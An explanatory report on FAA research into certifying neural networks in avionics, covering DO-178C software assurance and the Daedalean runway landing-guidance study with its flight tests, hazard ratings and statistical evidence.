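# FAA research on certifying neural networks for aircraft

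## How aircraft software is approved, and why neural networks do not fit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and a manufacturer must show the agency that a new kind of system is safe before putting it into a certified aircraft. Engineers and regulators settled long ago how to show this for ordinary software, but they have not yet done so for neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training software adjusts the weights over many rounds until the function's outputs match a collection of examples, so nobody chooses them one by one. Avionics companies want to use neural networks for tasks they do well and that engineers cannot program by hand to the same accuracy, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

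The FAA funds research into what evidence could replace the usual kind when aircraft software uses neural networks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) traces the difficulty with these networks to an assumption behind conventional methods that a designer can explain every aspect of a system's design.

### From the severity of a failure to the evidence

The basic rules are short and do not specify any technology. The designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure stay within acceptable limits. The rule for small airplanes, *Equipment, systems, and installations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets those limits by requiring more severe failure conditions to be less likely. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, a hazardous one extremely remote and a major one remote. "Failure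 condition" means the effect, not the broken part. A proposed FAA rule defined it as a condition that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people, and to which one or more failures or errors contribute.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. A stall warning system alerts the pilot before that happens. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on the corresponding rule for large transport airplanes, gives this system as an example of what the rule covers. The rule applies to a stall warning system that the manufacturer relies on to meet another requirement, but not to how the airplane itself behaves in a stall.

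The designer first works out what would happen if the function failed. The warning could stay silent when the pilot needs it, or sound for no reason. Each failure condition then gets one of five ratings: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is a study of a camera-based landing aid by the Swiss company Daedalean. The study rates a failure as minor if it slightly increases the crew's workload, and as major if it greatly reduces safety margins and adds to the workload.

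The ratings set the design assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorously the company must develop and check the component. Levels run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The requirements are looser for aircraft that put fewer people at risk. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause a loss of control. If the designer of the stall warning judges that a silent failure could be catastrophic, the software gets level A.

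The maker of a sensor can estimate how often it will wear out, but software does not wear out; a flaw in it produces the same error every time the same circumstances arise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not apply to software, and that conclusions about its quality are dangerous unless someone has tested every possible input. Nobody can do that for a real program, so aviation judges software by how rigorously it was developed. The standard for this is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence needed to show that a company has met them, with more objectives at higher levels.

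The law does not require companies to use DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one. A company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. A company that cannot follow it may propose another means, as it would have to for a neural network.

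### Traceability and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, the developer writes requirements in layers before writing the source code. For the stall warning, the system requirement might be to alert the pilot before the wing stalls. A high-level software requirement would be to switch on the warning when either of two angle sensors reads above the limit for the current flap setting. Low-level requirements would specify how to read each sensor, look up the limit and make the comparison.

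Traceability means that the developer records the links from high-level requirements to system requirements, from low-level requirements to high-level ones, from code to low-level requirements, and from each test to the requirement it checks. A reviewer can then find the requirement behind any line of code and the code that implements any requirement.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, so the tests can miss code that no requirement mentions, such as a branch a programmer has left in that mutes the warning below a certain airspeed. Structural coverage analysis is meant to catch such code. The developer measures which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercise, and has to account for any part they miss. Writing an extra test from the code itself does not satisfy the objective, because such a test can only confirm that the code behaves as written.

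The required measure of test coverage depends on the software's level. The warning's central decision is "left sensor high, or right sensor high". The weakest measure, statement coverage, requires every statement to run at least once, so one test that triggers the warning would cover this part of the program. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false. Two tests are enough for that, one with only the left sensor high and one with neither high, but a faulty program that ignored the right sensor would pass both. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would expose this fault because the developer must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which here takes a third test with only the right sensor high.

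| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Code structure that those tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statements |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

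Hayhurst and colleagues described these objectives for the earlier edition, DO-178B. The FAA treats the two editions' software levels as consistent, and LDRA, which sells testing tools, says DO-178C requires MC/DC for level A.

Testing every combination of $n$ inputs takes $2^n$ tests, so MC/DC is a compromise that generally needs a minimum of $n+1$. Hayhurst and colleagues reported on some 20,000 logical expressions in five level A units from two airplane models. About four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, running every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Running so few tests is reasonable because a human programmer built the expression out of separate conditions, each with a purpose that someone can look up.

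### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose the company replaces the comparison with a trained network that takes in the angle, the airspeed, the flap setting and a few other measurements, and either issues a warning or does not. The system requirement stays the same. The DAL does too, because a missed warning is just as dangerous whatever its cause. The FAA expects the existing method of assigning levels to work as a starting point for neural networks as well.

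In conventional engineering, the designer derives each lower requirement from the one above it and can justify the step. With a neural network, the FAA says, "those links are broken". Training produces the implementation directly, so the designer has no low-level requirements from which to write it, and the weights are the only low-level description. If one weight is 0.32, no requirement about stalls explains why it is not 0.35, and changing it might slightly alter the output for many combinations of angle and airspeed at once. The FAA describes networks with thousands of weights. Balduzzi and colleagues say networks usually have millions, and that nobody can inspect or understand individual weights after training in the way they can with source code.

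Structural coverage fails in a different way: it becomes too easy. In *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (2023), Trung Pham, the agency's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, showed the code of a basic network as three short nested loops. They run through the layers, the neurons in each layer, and the neurons of the layer before. For neuron $j$ in layer $i$ the program computes

$$a^{(i)}_j = \varphi\Big(\sum_k w^{(i)}_{kj}\, a^{(i-1)}_k\Big)$$

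That is, it multiplies each output $a$ of the previous layer by a weight $w$, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\varphi$. This code contains almost no decisions. A single input runs every line of the loops and makes each loop condition both true and false. If $\varphi$ contains a branch (a common choice turns negative sums into zero), covering it takes at most a few more inputs. The company could therefore report complete coverage almost at once, even if the weights were random numbers. Running every branch of the hand-written program helps test the warning because what the warning does depends on which branch runs. In the network it depends on the weights, which coverage analysis does not examine.

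According to Pham, DO-178C can be used to verify that the code correctly represents the network's algorithm, but not that the network fits its training data or that the parameters satisfy the functional requirements. He also listed a third shortcoming, that the standard cannot enforce the protection of the code and parameter values. This one looks less serious, at least if he meant protection against unrecorded changes, because Balduzzi and colleagues reviewed the DO-178C objectives group by group and judged that its configuration management (the controlled storage and updating of everything the developers produce) applies directly to machine learning.

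Neural networks also make failures harder to analyze. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a component can fail and trace the consequences of each. For a conventional stall warning, the list might include a stuck sensor, a broken wire or a loss of power. A neural network can also fail when its hardware works and its code is correct, by returning a wrong answer for some unremarkable combination of inputs. The FAA concedes that such behavior "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensive stress testing of the network, followed by further tests in the system and the aircraft. This would certainly find some failures, but it would not produce a complete list. Drawing conclusions from partial testing is also riskier here than with conventional software, because traceability and coverage no longer support the tests.

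These points follow from how networks are built rather than from experiments. They are hard to dispute, but they have limits. The code and hardware that run the network are conventional engineering, and companies can assure them in the conventional way. Companies still lack an argument that this particular function, with these particular weights, meets the requirement. That gap matters less at lower criticality levels. At level D, the developer does not have to provide tests of low-level requirements or structural coverage, the two items a network cannot supply in any meaningful form. The FAA says it plans to start with low-criticality uses to gain experience where less is at stake. Judging by the table, these also seem to be the uses where the existing standard requires the least of what a network cannot supply.

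The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations, which predate the use of software in aircraft, to be adequate for trained networks. But it finds problems in the guidance that supports them, including DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C for electronic hardware.

### Learned and learning AI

That confidence about the regulations extends only to what the FAA calls learned AI, a model that its developers train beforehand and then freeze. It does not extend to learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

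A learned model does not change after training, so the designer can assess it once, before it enters service. The company may record data in flight and use them to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the company can issue updates. The in-service monitoring program for the rest of the aircraft also covers any drift from the conditions the designer originally considered.

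Learning AI has no final version to assess, so the designer would have to assure the learning process itself. A system that was safe on delivery might later learn something false and get worse. Here the FAA does think new regulations may be necessary, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification. It treats learning AI as a lower-priority research topic.

A neural network with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same input, so the common worry that neural networks behave randomly does not apply to it. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, described learned AI as producing deterministic algorithms. (The roadmap also mentions the "stochastic nature of AI", which fits the training process better than the frozen network.) Engineers can test a frozen network as often as they like, but they cannot derive from its weights what it will do on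 an input they have not tried.

### Who does the research, and what a report counts for

The FAA publishes much of its research through its William J. Hughes Technical Center in New Jersey, which sponsors studies by companies. The center also supported the 2001 tutorial on MC/DC, so it was working on the evidence used to approve software well before it worked on neural networks.

In 2022 an outside advisory body, the Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC), recommended that the FAA write a roadmap. Its aircraft safety subcommittee later repeated the request in a finding that Pham reproduced. The subcommittee said companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products because they could not tell how to get them certified. It wanted to know in what order the FAA would issue guidance for systems of different criticality, for different kinds of training data,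 and for updates to models already in service. It called other regulators' roadmaps vague and of no use to industry. The FAA hired Pham in June 2022 and, according to Pham's chronology, released the roadmap in August 2024.

Regulations are legally binding. Circulars such as the one on DO-178C are not, but they describe what the FAA will accept. Reports sponsored by the Technical Center are not binding either, and they do not set out what the agency will accept. Each opens with a notice that the findings are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the agency's views, and that the document does not constitute FAA policy. The Daedalean study carries this notice, as does *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by Paul, Prince and colleagues at General Electric's successor companies. As late as July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues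 wrote that existing certification standards may not be adequate for machine learning. The FAA may draw on such work when it makes policy, and Balduzzi and colleagues wrote that it would. Until it does, a company that wants to use a method from one of these reports has to argue for it to the agency on a particular project.

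## The runway guidance system in flight, and what its failures could cause

Balduzzi and colleagues studied a working prototype camera system called the Visual Landing System (VLS). Its maker, Daedalean, is a Zurich company that develops flight control software. Daedalean had already written two reports with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how to assure neural networks, and the FAA project applied those ideas to a real product. The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021. The final report is dated November 2021, but the FAA did not put it online until May 23, 2022, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*.

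The project had five goals:

- evaluate the technology on landing guidance for small private aircraft, as a low-risk first use
- test whether Daedalean's W-shaped development process can satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification process
- inform FAA policy on machine learning
- find out whether camera guidance could serve as a backup when GPS fails or receives false signals
- inform future requirements for optional safety equipment, and future industry standards

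Landing is a sensible place to start because 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial airplanes happen in that phase, according to EASA figures that Balduzzi and colleagues cite. Camera-based guidance also needs no equipment on the ground.

### From a camera image to a position

The camera takes six images a second, each about 12 megapixels. A neural network called the runway detector draws a box around anything it classifies as a runway. Conventional software links the boxes from successive images into a track, which becomes available for selection only after enough detections. The pilot then selects the runway, or the flight plan specifies it.

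The software enlarges the box around that runway to three times its size, to include some of the surroundings, and resizes the result to 128 by 128 pixels. This image goes to the runway extractor, a set of four neural networks with about 2.25 million weights each. The networks have the same design but started training from different random weights. Each network estimates six numbers: two coordinates for the point where the runway's long edges would meet if extended, three angles describing how the runway lies in the image, and the distance in pixels to the near end of the runway. Daedalean chose these numbers over the positions of the runway's four corners because trees sometimes hide a corner, and a small error in one corner's position can cause a large error in the altitude estimate.

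Each network also estimates how uncertain its numbers are. Suppose network $m$ gives the value $\mu_m$ with variance $\sigma_m^2$ for one of the six. The combined estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\gamma=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\mu_m,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\sigma_m^2+\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}(\mu_m-\hat\gamma)^2$$

The first part of the variance reflects how hard the image is to read, for example because the runway is far away. The second part grows when the networks disagree, which may mean that their training data did not prepare them for this kind of image. If they put the near end of the runway at 40, 40, 42 and 42 pixels, each with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 41 with a variance of 2. Comparing the networks only helps if they make different mistakes, and four similar networks trained on the same data could agree on a wrong answer.

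Next, an ordinary formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. The software cannot determine the scale from one camera image, because a runway 30 meters wide seen from one kilometer looks the same as one twice as large seen from two kilometers. It therefore looks up the runway's width in a database. If that width is 5% too small, the computed distance and altitude will also be 5% too small, but the angles to the runway will be correct.

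The last step is a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements. It predicts the current pose from the previous one and a simple model of a descending aircraft, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. For a single quantity the correction is

$$\hat x = x_{\text{pred}} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z-x_{\text{pred}})$$

where $z$ is the measurement, $R$ its variance and $P$ the variance of the prediction. With a predicted altitude of 100 meters (variance 4) and a measured one of 106 (variance 8), the filter outputs 102. It works well against errors that change from one image to the next, but it cannot remove one that stays the same throughout the approach. The pilot sees the result as a horizontal and a vertical deviation from the desired path, as with a radio-based instrument landing system.

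Daedalean intended the VLS for daylight and good weather, with visibility of at least 4 kilometers and the sun more than 5° above the horizon. The runway needs a hard surface, clear markings and an entry in the database. Guidance starts at most 2 nautical miles from the runway and stops at 0.3 nautical miles. At 70 knots, the aircraft reaches the runway about 15 seconds later, so an aircraft landing itself would need another source of guidance for those seconds.

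### The Florida flights

On March 31, 2021, a pilot from the avionics manufacturer Avidyne flew a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing. Daedalean had invited two FAA observers on board and asked them to note whether the outline on the display fitted the runway, from how far away the system detected the runway, and whether the system lost it again. The two flights included eighteen approaches, not counting the landing back at Melbourne, Florida, at the end of each flight.

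| Flight | Runway | Approaches flown earlier for training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good; brief loss of the runway during sharp turns in two |
| 1 | Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good in two, failed in two |
| 1 | Melbourne 9L (return) | 4 | 1 | Good, on a steep 8° path |
| 2 | Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good; distance and altitude slightly too low in the first |
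| 2 | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began closer in as the light faded |
| 2 | Melbourne 9L (return) | 4 | 1 | No guidance in low light |

On the first approach, guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. GPS was the only reference, and Balduzzi and colleagues assumed it could be off by 10 meters. An error of that size is roughly 0.4° of vertical deviation near the end of the approach, so the flights could not have confirmed a much finer accuracy. The VLS also used GPS to help select the runway before each landing, so the flights were a weak test of a backup for GPS.

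In two approaches to Sebastian, the pilot deliberately made sharp turns, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The slow onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, so the software had to extrapolate the runway's position in the image between detections. This is probably the easiest of the day's problems to fix.

The failures at Vero Beach 12L are more serious. In the flight's sixth and eighth approaches, a parallel runway (presumably 12R, the larger of the pair) came into view first, and the system never locked onto 12L. Balduzzi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happened next. In their chapter on the flights, they write that the system withheld guidance because its estimates were too uncertain. In their appendix, they write that it tracked something outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. The appendix appears to swap the two flights'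 numbers, but both accounts are probably of the same two approaches. The difference matters because a pilot can easily ignore an empty display but may take a while to notice that guidance is wrong.

During cruise between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues attributed the false detections mostly to a lack of data and to a setting that favored finding every runway over avoiding false alarms. Requiring several detections in a row does little to prevent such errors, because the river looks like a runway in consecutive images.

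On the first approach to runway 12R at Vero Beach, the system estimated that the aircraft was slightly closer to the runway and lower than it really was. The error came from a slightly incorrect runway width in the database, not from the networks.

The second flight continued past sunset, so some of its approaches fell outside the operating limits. At Sebastian the system first detected the runway from about 1.4 nautical miles away, and always from more than 1, even when the runway was barely visible. On the return to Melbourne it did not detect the runway at all. The FAA pilots remarked that they could see the runway in the evening when the system did not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. This does not violate the specification, but it means a pilot cannot tell by looking out of the window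 whether the system will work.

AVweb (2022) summarized the results as robust performance on both trained and untrained runways. Seven of the eighteen approaches were to runways absent from the training data, and five of those went well, which seems too few to call performance on untrained runways robust.

The system in the aircraft also differed from the one in the report. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which checks whether an image belongs to the conditions the networks are meant for, was unfinished, so Daedalean had switched it off. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the later version easily detects the error in the sixth approach and gives no guidance. The aircraft carried an off-the-shelf computer with a graphics processor, and the software ran on Linux as an experimental platform. Daedalean did not intend either to meet certification standards.

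### What a failure could cause

Balduzzi and colleagues carried out a hazard analysis for two uses of the VLS. In one, a display advises a pilot who is flying the aircraft. In the other, which they included only as an example, the system steers an autopilot and no human is involved. They rated what would happen if the system failed to detect the runway, guide the aircraft or monitor itself. The most important ratings are these:

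| Failure | A pilot is advised | The aircraft lands itself |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Self-monitoring stops | Major | Catastrophic |
| *Resulting DAL for guidance and self-monitoring* | *C* | *A* |

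If the guidance stops, a pilot notices and lands by eye. If the guidance is wrong, the pilot should eventually see that it doesn't match the view outside, but with less margin left. An autopilot could follow the wrong guidance into the ground. Balduzzi and colleagues say that using the guidance with an autopilot requires an independent system to cross-check it. In 2026, Paul and colleagues addressed the problem of level A for another runway alignment system.

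All the ratings for the advisory use assume daylight and good weather, so the pilot's eyesight is effectively the backup. The display helps the pilot check the guidance by drawing the runway's outline over the camera image. If the outline fits, the networks' output is correct, however they produced it. But the outline also fits when the database has the wrong runway width, so the pilot can't detect that error from the display's outline. Balduzzi and colleagues classed the resulting error at Vero Beach 12R as wrong guidance without a warning, since the prototype had no function to report it. They rate that failure condition as major, though it occurred in a mild form on the day of the tests.

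Level C already calls for tests of low-level requirements, which developers cannot provide for a neural network, so even the advisory version needs a new kind of evidence.

The detector gets only level D, because the pilot can reject a false detection or land without the system. This looks optimistic. Balduzzi and colleagues list locking onto the wrong runway, or onto something that is not a runway, among the possible causes of wrong guidance. A detector error can lead to either one, and the consequence is then major. Level D seems justified only if the pilot or the OOD detection reliably catches such errors.

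### How much eighteen approaches can prove

Even if all eighteen approaches had gone perfectly, the result would have been compatible with a system that fails in one approach out of seven. If each approach fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{18}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ is above about 15%.

In fact two approaches failed, and the same kind of calculation gives a 90% confidence interval of about 2% to 31% for the failure rate. Even this interval overstates the precision of the estimate, because the approaches were not a random sample. All took place on one day in one part of Florida, and both failures involved the same runway layout. Some of the tests were also deliberately difficult, which could have raised the observed failure rate.

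Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$ requires about $3/p$ approaches without a failure. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 approaches. Daedalean's data-collection approaches took about 90 seconds each, so the approaches alone would take 7,500 hours. Strictly speaking, the count would start again whenever Daedalean retrained the networks.

The flights are much better evidence about which failures can happen. A single landing approach is enough to show that a parallel runway can confuse the system. Tests of the extractor alone would have missed this problem, because Daedalean counts only images that contain a runway as valid inputs for the extractor. The flights also showed that the whole chain can run on an aircraft and guide it toward a runway that was not in the training data.

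### Daedalean since the study

Daedalean describes the FAA study as important preparation for certifying neural networks in the United States. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that nobody had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

Daedalean continued to develop the technology. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the interviewer Scerri about a later 70-nautical-mile flight in a Bell OH-58 helicopter that used no satellite navigation and ended with optical landing guidance. This made it a more direct test of the backup role than the Florida flights.

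The company's first candidate for certification was a different product, which finds other aircraft in camera images. It uses a neural network followed by a tracker, much like the first stage of the VLS. The application for PilotEye, the airplane version developed with Avidyne, was made in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. The FAA led the process, and EASA validated the work in parallel. Avionics News (2023) reported that Daedalean considered level C appropriate for a system that assists a human, and believed that much more autonomous systems were not close to certification.

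AIN (2025) reported in May that Daedalean had applied to EASA to certify the helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. In June, AIN (2025) wrote that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that Daedalean expected certification of both products by the end of 2025. As of late 2026, neither regulator appears to have announced an approval.

In January 2026 Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million) and that Daedalean's civil aviation work would continue. In *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean*, Warwick described Destinus as a former hypersonic aircraft startup that now makes uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers. Its founder, Mikhail Kokorich, said the two companies would speed up the use of autonomous systems in Destinus's interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, according to ASDNews'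 *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026).

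## What the recorded images and the statistics show

Test flights cannot include enough approaches to prove a low failure rate, so the FAA study relies mainly on recorded images and statistical arguments about them. Daedalean collected and used the images under a process meant to provide learning assurance. Learning assurance is evidence, gathered throughout data collection and training, that a model will perform as required on inputs it has not seen.

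### The W-shaped process

Developers of conventional aircraft systems follow a V-shaped process. They work down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code and hardware, then back up, checking each level against its requirements. In a joint study that ended in March 2020, Daedalean and EASA proposed adding a second V in the middle for training the network, which turns the V into a W. They used the landing system as their example. A second study, completed in May 2021, used Daedalean's traffic detection system and covered the later steps, such as moving a trained network onto aircraft hardware. AIN reported that month that both studies had contributed to guidance EASA had just released for consultation. EASA issued its guidance in December 2021, and according to Avionics News (2023) it requires companies to comply with the W-shaped process.

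The process has nine steps:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers specify what the network must do and in which conditions. The runway extractor, for example, has to work within set limits for brightness, contrast and sharpness.
2. **Data management.** The developers define the operating space, meaning all the inputs the network is meant for and how likely each is. They draw three separate datasets from it, for training, validation and testing.
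3. **Learning process management.** They choose candidate network designs, a training method, error measures and target values before training starts.
4. **Model training.** They train one network after another and compare them on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen network on the test set and study its errors.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware.
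7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check that the converted network still performs as well, by itself and with the software around it.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Reviewers confirm that the developers kept the test set out of training and that the data match the requirements.
9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the finished component against the requirements from the first step.

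The first and last steps, which deal with requirements, are conventional engineering. The steps in between are supposed to justify a statistical argument that errors on the test set indicate how large the errors will be in service, provided the data represent the operating space and nobody has tuned the network to the test set. This argument would make up for the missing links between requirements and individual weights.

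### The data and the missing test set

Annotators marked the runway by hand in more than 200,000 camera images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, taking about 20 seconds for each. Daedalean also generated 30,000 synthetic images from 3D scenes. Random changes to brightness, rotation and viewpoint turned the training images into about 100 million examples but added no new runways.

Systematic annotation errors are especially dangerous because the network can learn to repeat them, and comparing its output with the same annotations will not reveal them. Daedalean therefore separated the annotators from the developers. The developers inspected a random sample from each batch and could only accept or reject the whole batch, because correcting the mistakes they found would have fixed the sample but not the rest of the batch. Each dataset also includes checksums of its source files,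 so a reviewer can trace it back to the original flight recordings.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how well the data cover the operating space by dividing the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, about 700 of which contained data. The empty cells mostly represent situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from well off to one side of the runway. This measure can overstate coverage, since a single image is enough to fill a cell and only position counts. Dividing all six pose parameters just as finely would give a million cells, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. The data also included too little bad weather, no desert backgrounds and no runways wider than 50 meters. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data are not complete enough.

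The larger gap is the lack of an annotated test set. Daedalean set some recordings aside for one but never annotated them, because the system was still in its design phase and the work would have cost too much. It used the validation images instead. That weakens the evidence, because developers use validation results to decide what to try next. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with four training experiments on the runway detector. The first network did well on the training images but increasingly badly on the validation images, so the developers simplified it and varied the training images more. They kept making changes until the validation results met the target. After enough rounds, a network may do well on the validation set partly because the developers selected it for that.

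### Known and unseen runways

The six validation sets contain about 2,000 images each. One consists of random frames from approaches that Daedalean also used for training, so an almost identical image, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, may be in the training set. Three contain complete approaches that Daedalean held back from training, but the training data includes other approaches to the same runways. One is synthetic, and one contains only runways absent from the training data.

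The table gives errors in one of the extractor's six outputs, the distance in the image to the near end of the runway. The last column shows how often the error was within the network's own estimate of one standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed and the estimates are right, the figure should be about 68%.

| Validation set | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Within estimated uncertainty |
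|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames, known runways | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Held-out approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Held-out approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Held-out approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Unseen runways | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was about eleven times as large on unseen runways as on random frames from known runways. The network's uncertainty estimates did not grow enough to match. This is worse than the errors themselves because the Kalman filter weights each measurement by these estimates.

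Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network memorized some aspects of the runways in the training set, and they suggest using more data, a simpler network or stronger variation of the training images. They also conclude that the network generalizes well to new images of known runways. The Buochs and Florida results support this, but the Brno results do not, because the network's uncertainty estimates were about as poor at Brno as on unseen runways.

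These figures come from partway through training, so the final network may have done better, but a later comparison of error distributions still shows larger and systematically shifted errors on unseen runways. The sample is also small. An approach yields about 540 frames, so 2,000 images cover only about four approaches, unless Daedalean used only some frames from each.

### What the generalization bound guarantees

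Generalization is a model's performance on inputs from the operating space that were not used in its development. Statisticians can bound it in two ways. The first uses the complexity of the network and the amount of training data, but it gives very weak results for large networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite an image classifier that achieved 65% accuracy in validation, when theory guaranteed just over 5%. They therefore used the second method, which is to measure errors on a large sample and calculate how far the sample average could be from the true average.

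They first divided each error by the standard deviation that the network had estimated for it. An error of 10 pixels with an estimated standard deviation of 20 counts as 0.5. If these scaled errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent ones has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. It follows that, with probability $1-\delta$, the true average $\mu$ and the measured average $\bar e$ satisfy

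$$|\mu-\bar e|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for the normal distribution. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that $\sigma$ is at most 5 and set $\delta=10^{-7}/12$, so that twelve such statements, on the averages and spreads of all six outputs, hold together with probability $1-10^{-7}$. The inverse error function is then about 4.07. For a million test images, the bound is $1.414\times5\times4.07/1000$, or about 0.029.

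Daedalean did not have a million test images, so Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, which they called optimistic, that a test set of that size would give the same averages they had measured on the validation set. With the roughly 12,000 validation images they had, the bound is about 0.26. That figure uses a $\sigma$ of 5, which is very cautious, since the measured values were between 0.5 and 0.75. If $\sigma$ were known to be below 0.8, the same 12,000 images would give a bound of about 0.04. The sample size is therefore less of a problem than the formula's assumptions.

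One assumption behind the bound is that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the extractor's errors persist for about 3 seconds on average, or 18 frames. A million frames therefore carry about as much information as 56,000 independent images, which raises the bound from 0.029 to about 0.12. Even this is too favorable, because errors on the same runway can share a cause. A million frames is about 1,850 approaches, and if all of them were to the same 14 airports, the result would be weak evidence about the extractor's errors at any other airport.

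Balduzzi and colleagues also excluded one runway from the calculation because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. They disclosed this and explained that the bias would have shifted the vertical guidance in their later simulations. But a guarantee for new runways needs to account for biased ones, and their bound applies only to a set of runways from which they had already removed one.

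Even without that runway, the range for the true average error excludes zero for four of the six outputs. For the horizontal position of the point where the runway's edges would meet, the range is 0.255 to 0.313. The bias is small, but the Kalman filter is designed for errors that average zero and cannot remove it.

A bound on the average error does not limit rare large errors. If one image in a thousand, or about one every two approaches, produced an error of 20 estimated standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Such errors could also satisfy the bound that Balduzzi and colleagues derived for the spread. Only the assumption that errors are normally distributed rules them out, because errors that large are practically impossible under a normal distribution. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors were close to normal overall but deviated mostly at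 the extremes, which matter most for safety.

Balduzzi and colleagues also assumed independent errors when they analyzed the whole system. They simulated two landing approaches, adding random errors to the extractor's outputs that were independent from frame to frame, and the Kalman filter removed most of the noise. Averaging 12 independent errors over two seconds makes them about 3.5 times smaller, but averaging errors that last three seconds hardly helps. They also treated the detector's misses as independent. On that assumption, if the detector misses 10% of images, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking is 1.6% when the software stops tracking after five consecutive misses, and about one in six million when it stops after ten. If misses came in runs of 18 images, as the extractor's errors tend to, waiting for ten would be hardly any safer than waiting for five.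 Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the correlation and say that a complete analysis would have to deal with it.

### What the network looks at

A network could get the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by recognizing a familiar building beside a runway. To check for this, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred one 8-pixel-wide square at a time across the whole image and measured how much the computed pose changed. It changed most when the square covered the runway's corners and edges or the horizon, and little elsewhere.

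The researchers also blurred larger parts of the image throughout one approach each at Brno, Buochs and an airport in Florida. Blurring the runway almost always increased the errors much more than blurring everything else. Each approach had exceptions lasting between 8 and 20 seconds, which the researchers marked for further study. At Buochs, the network relied less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer.

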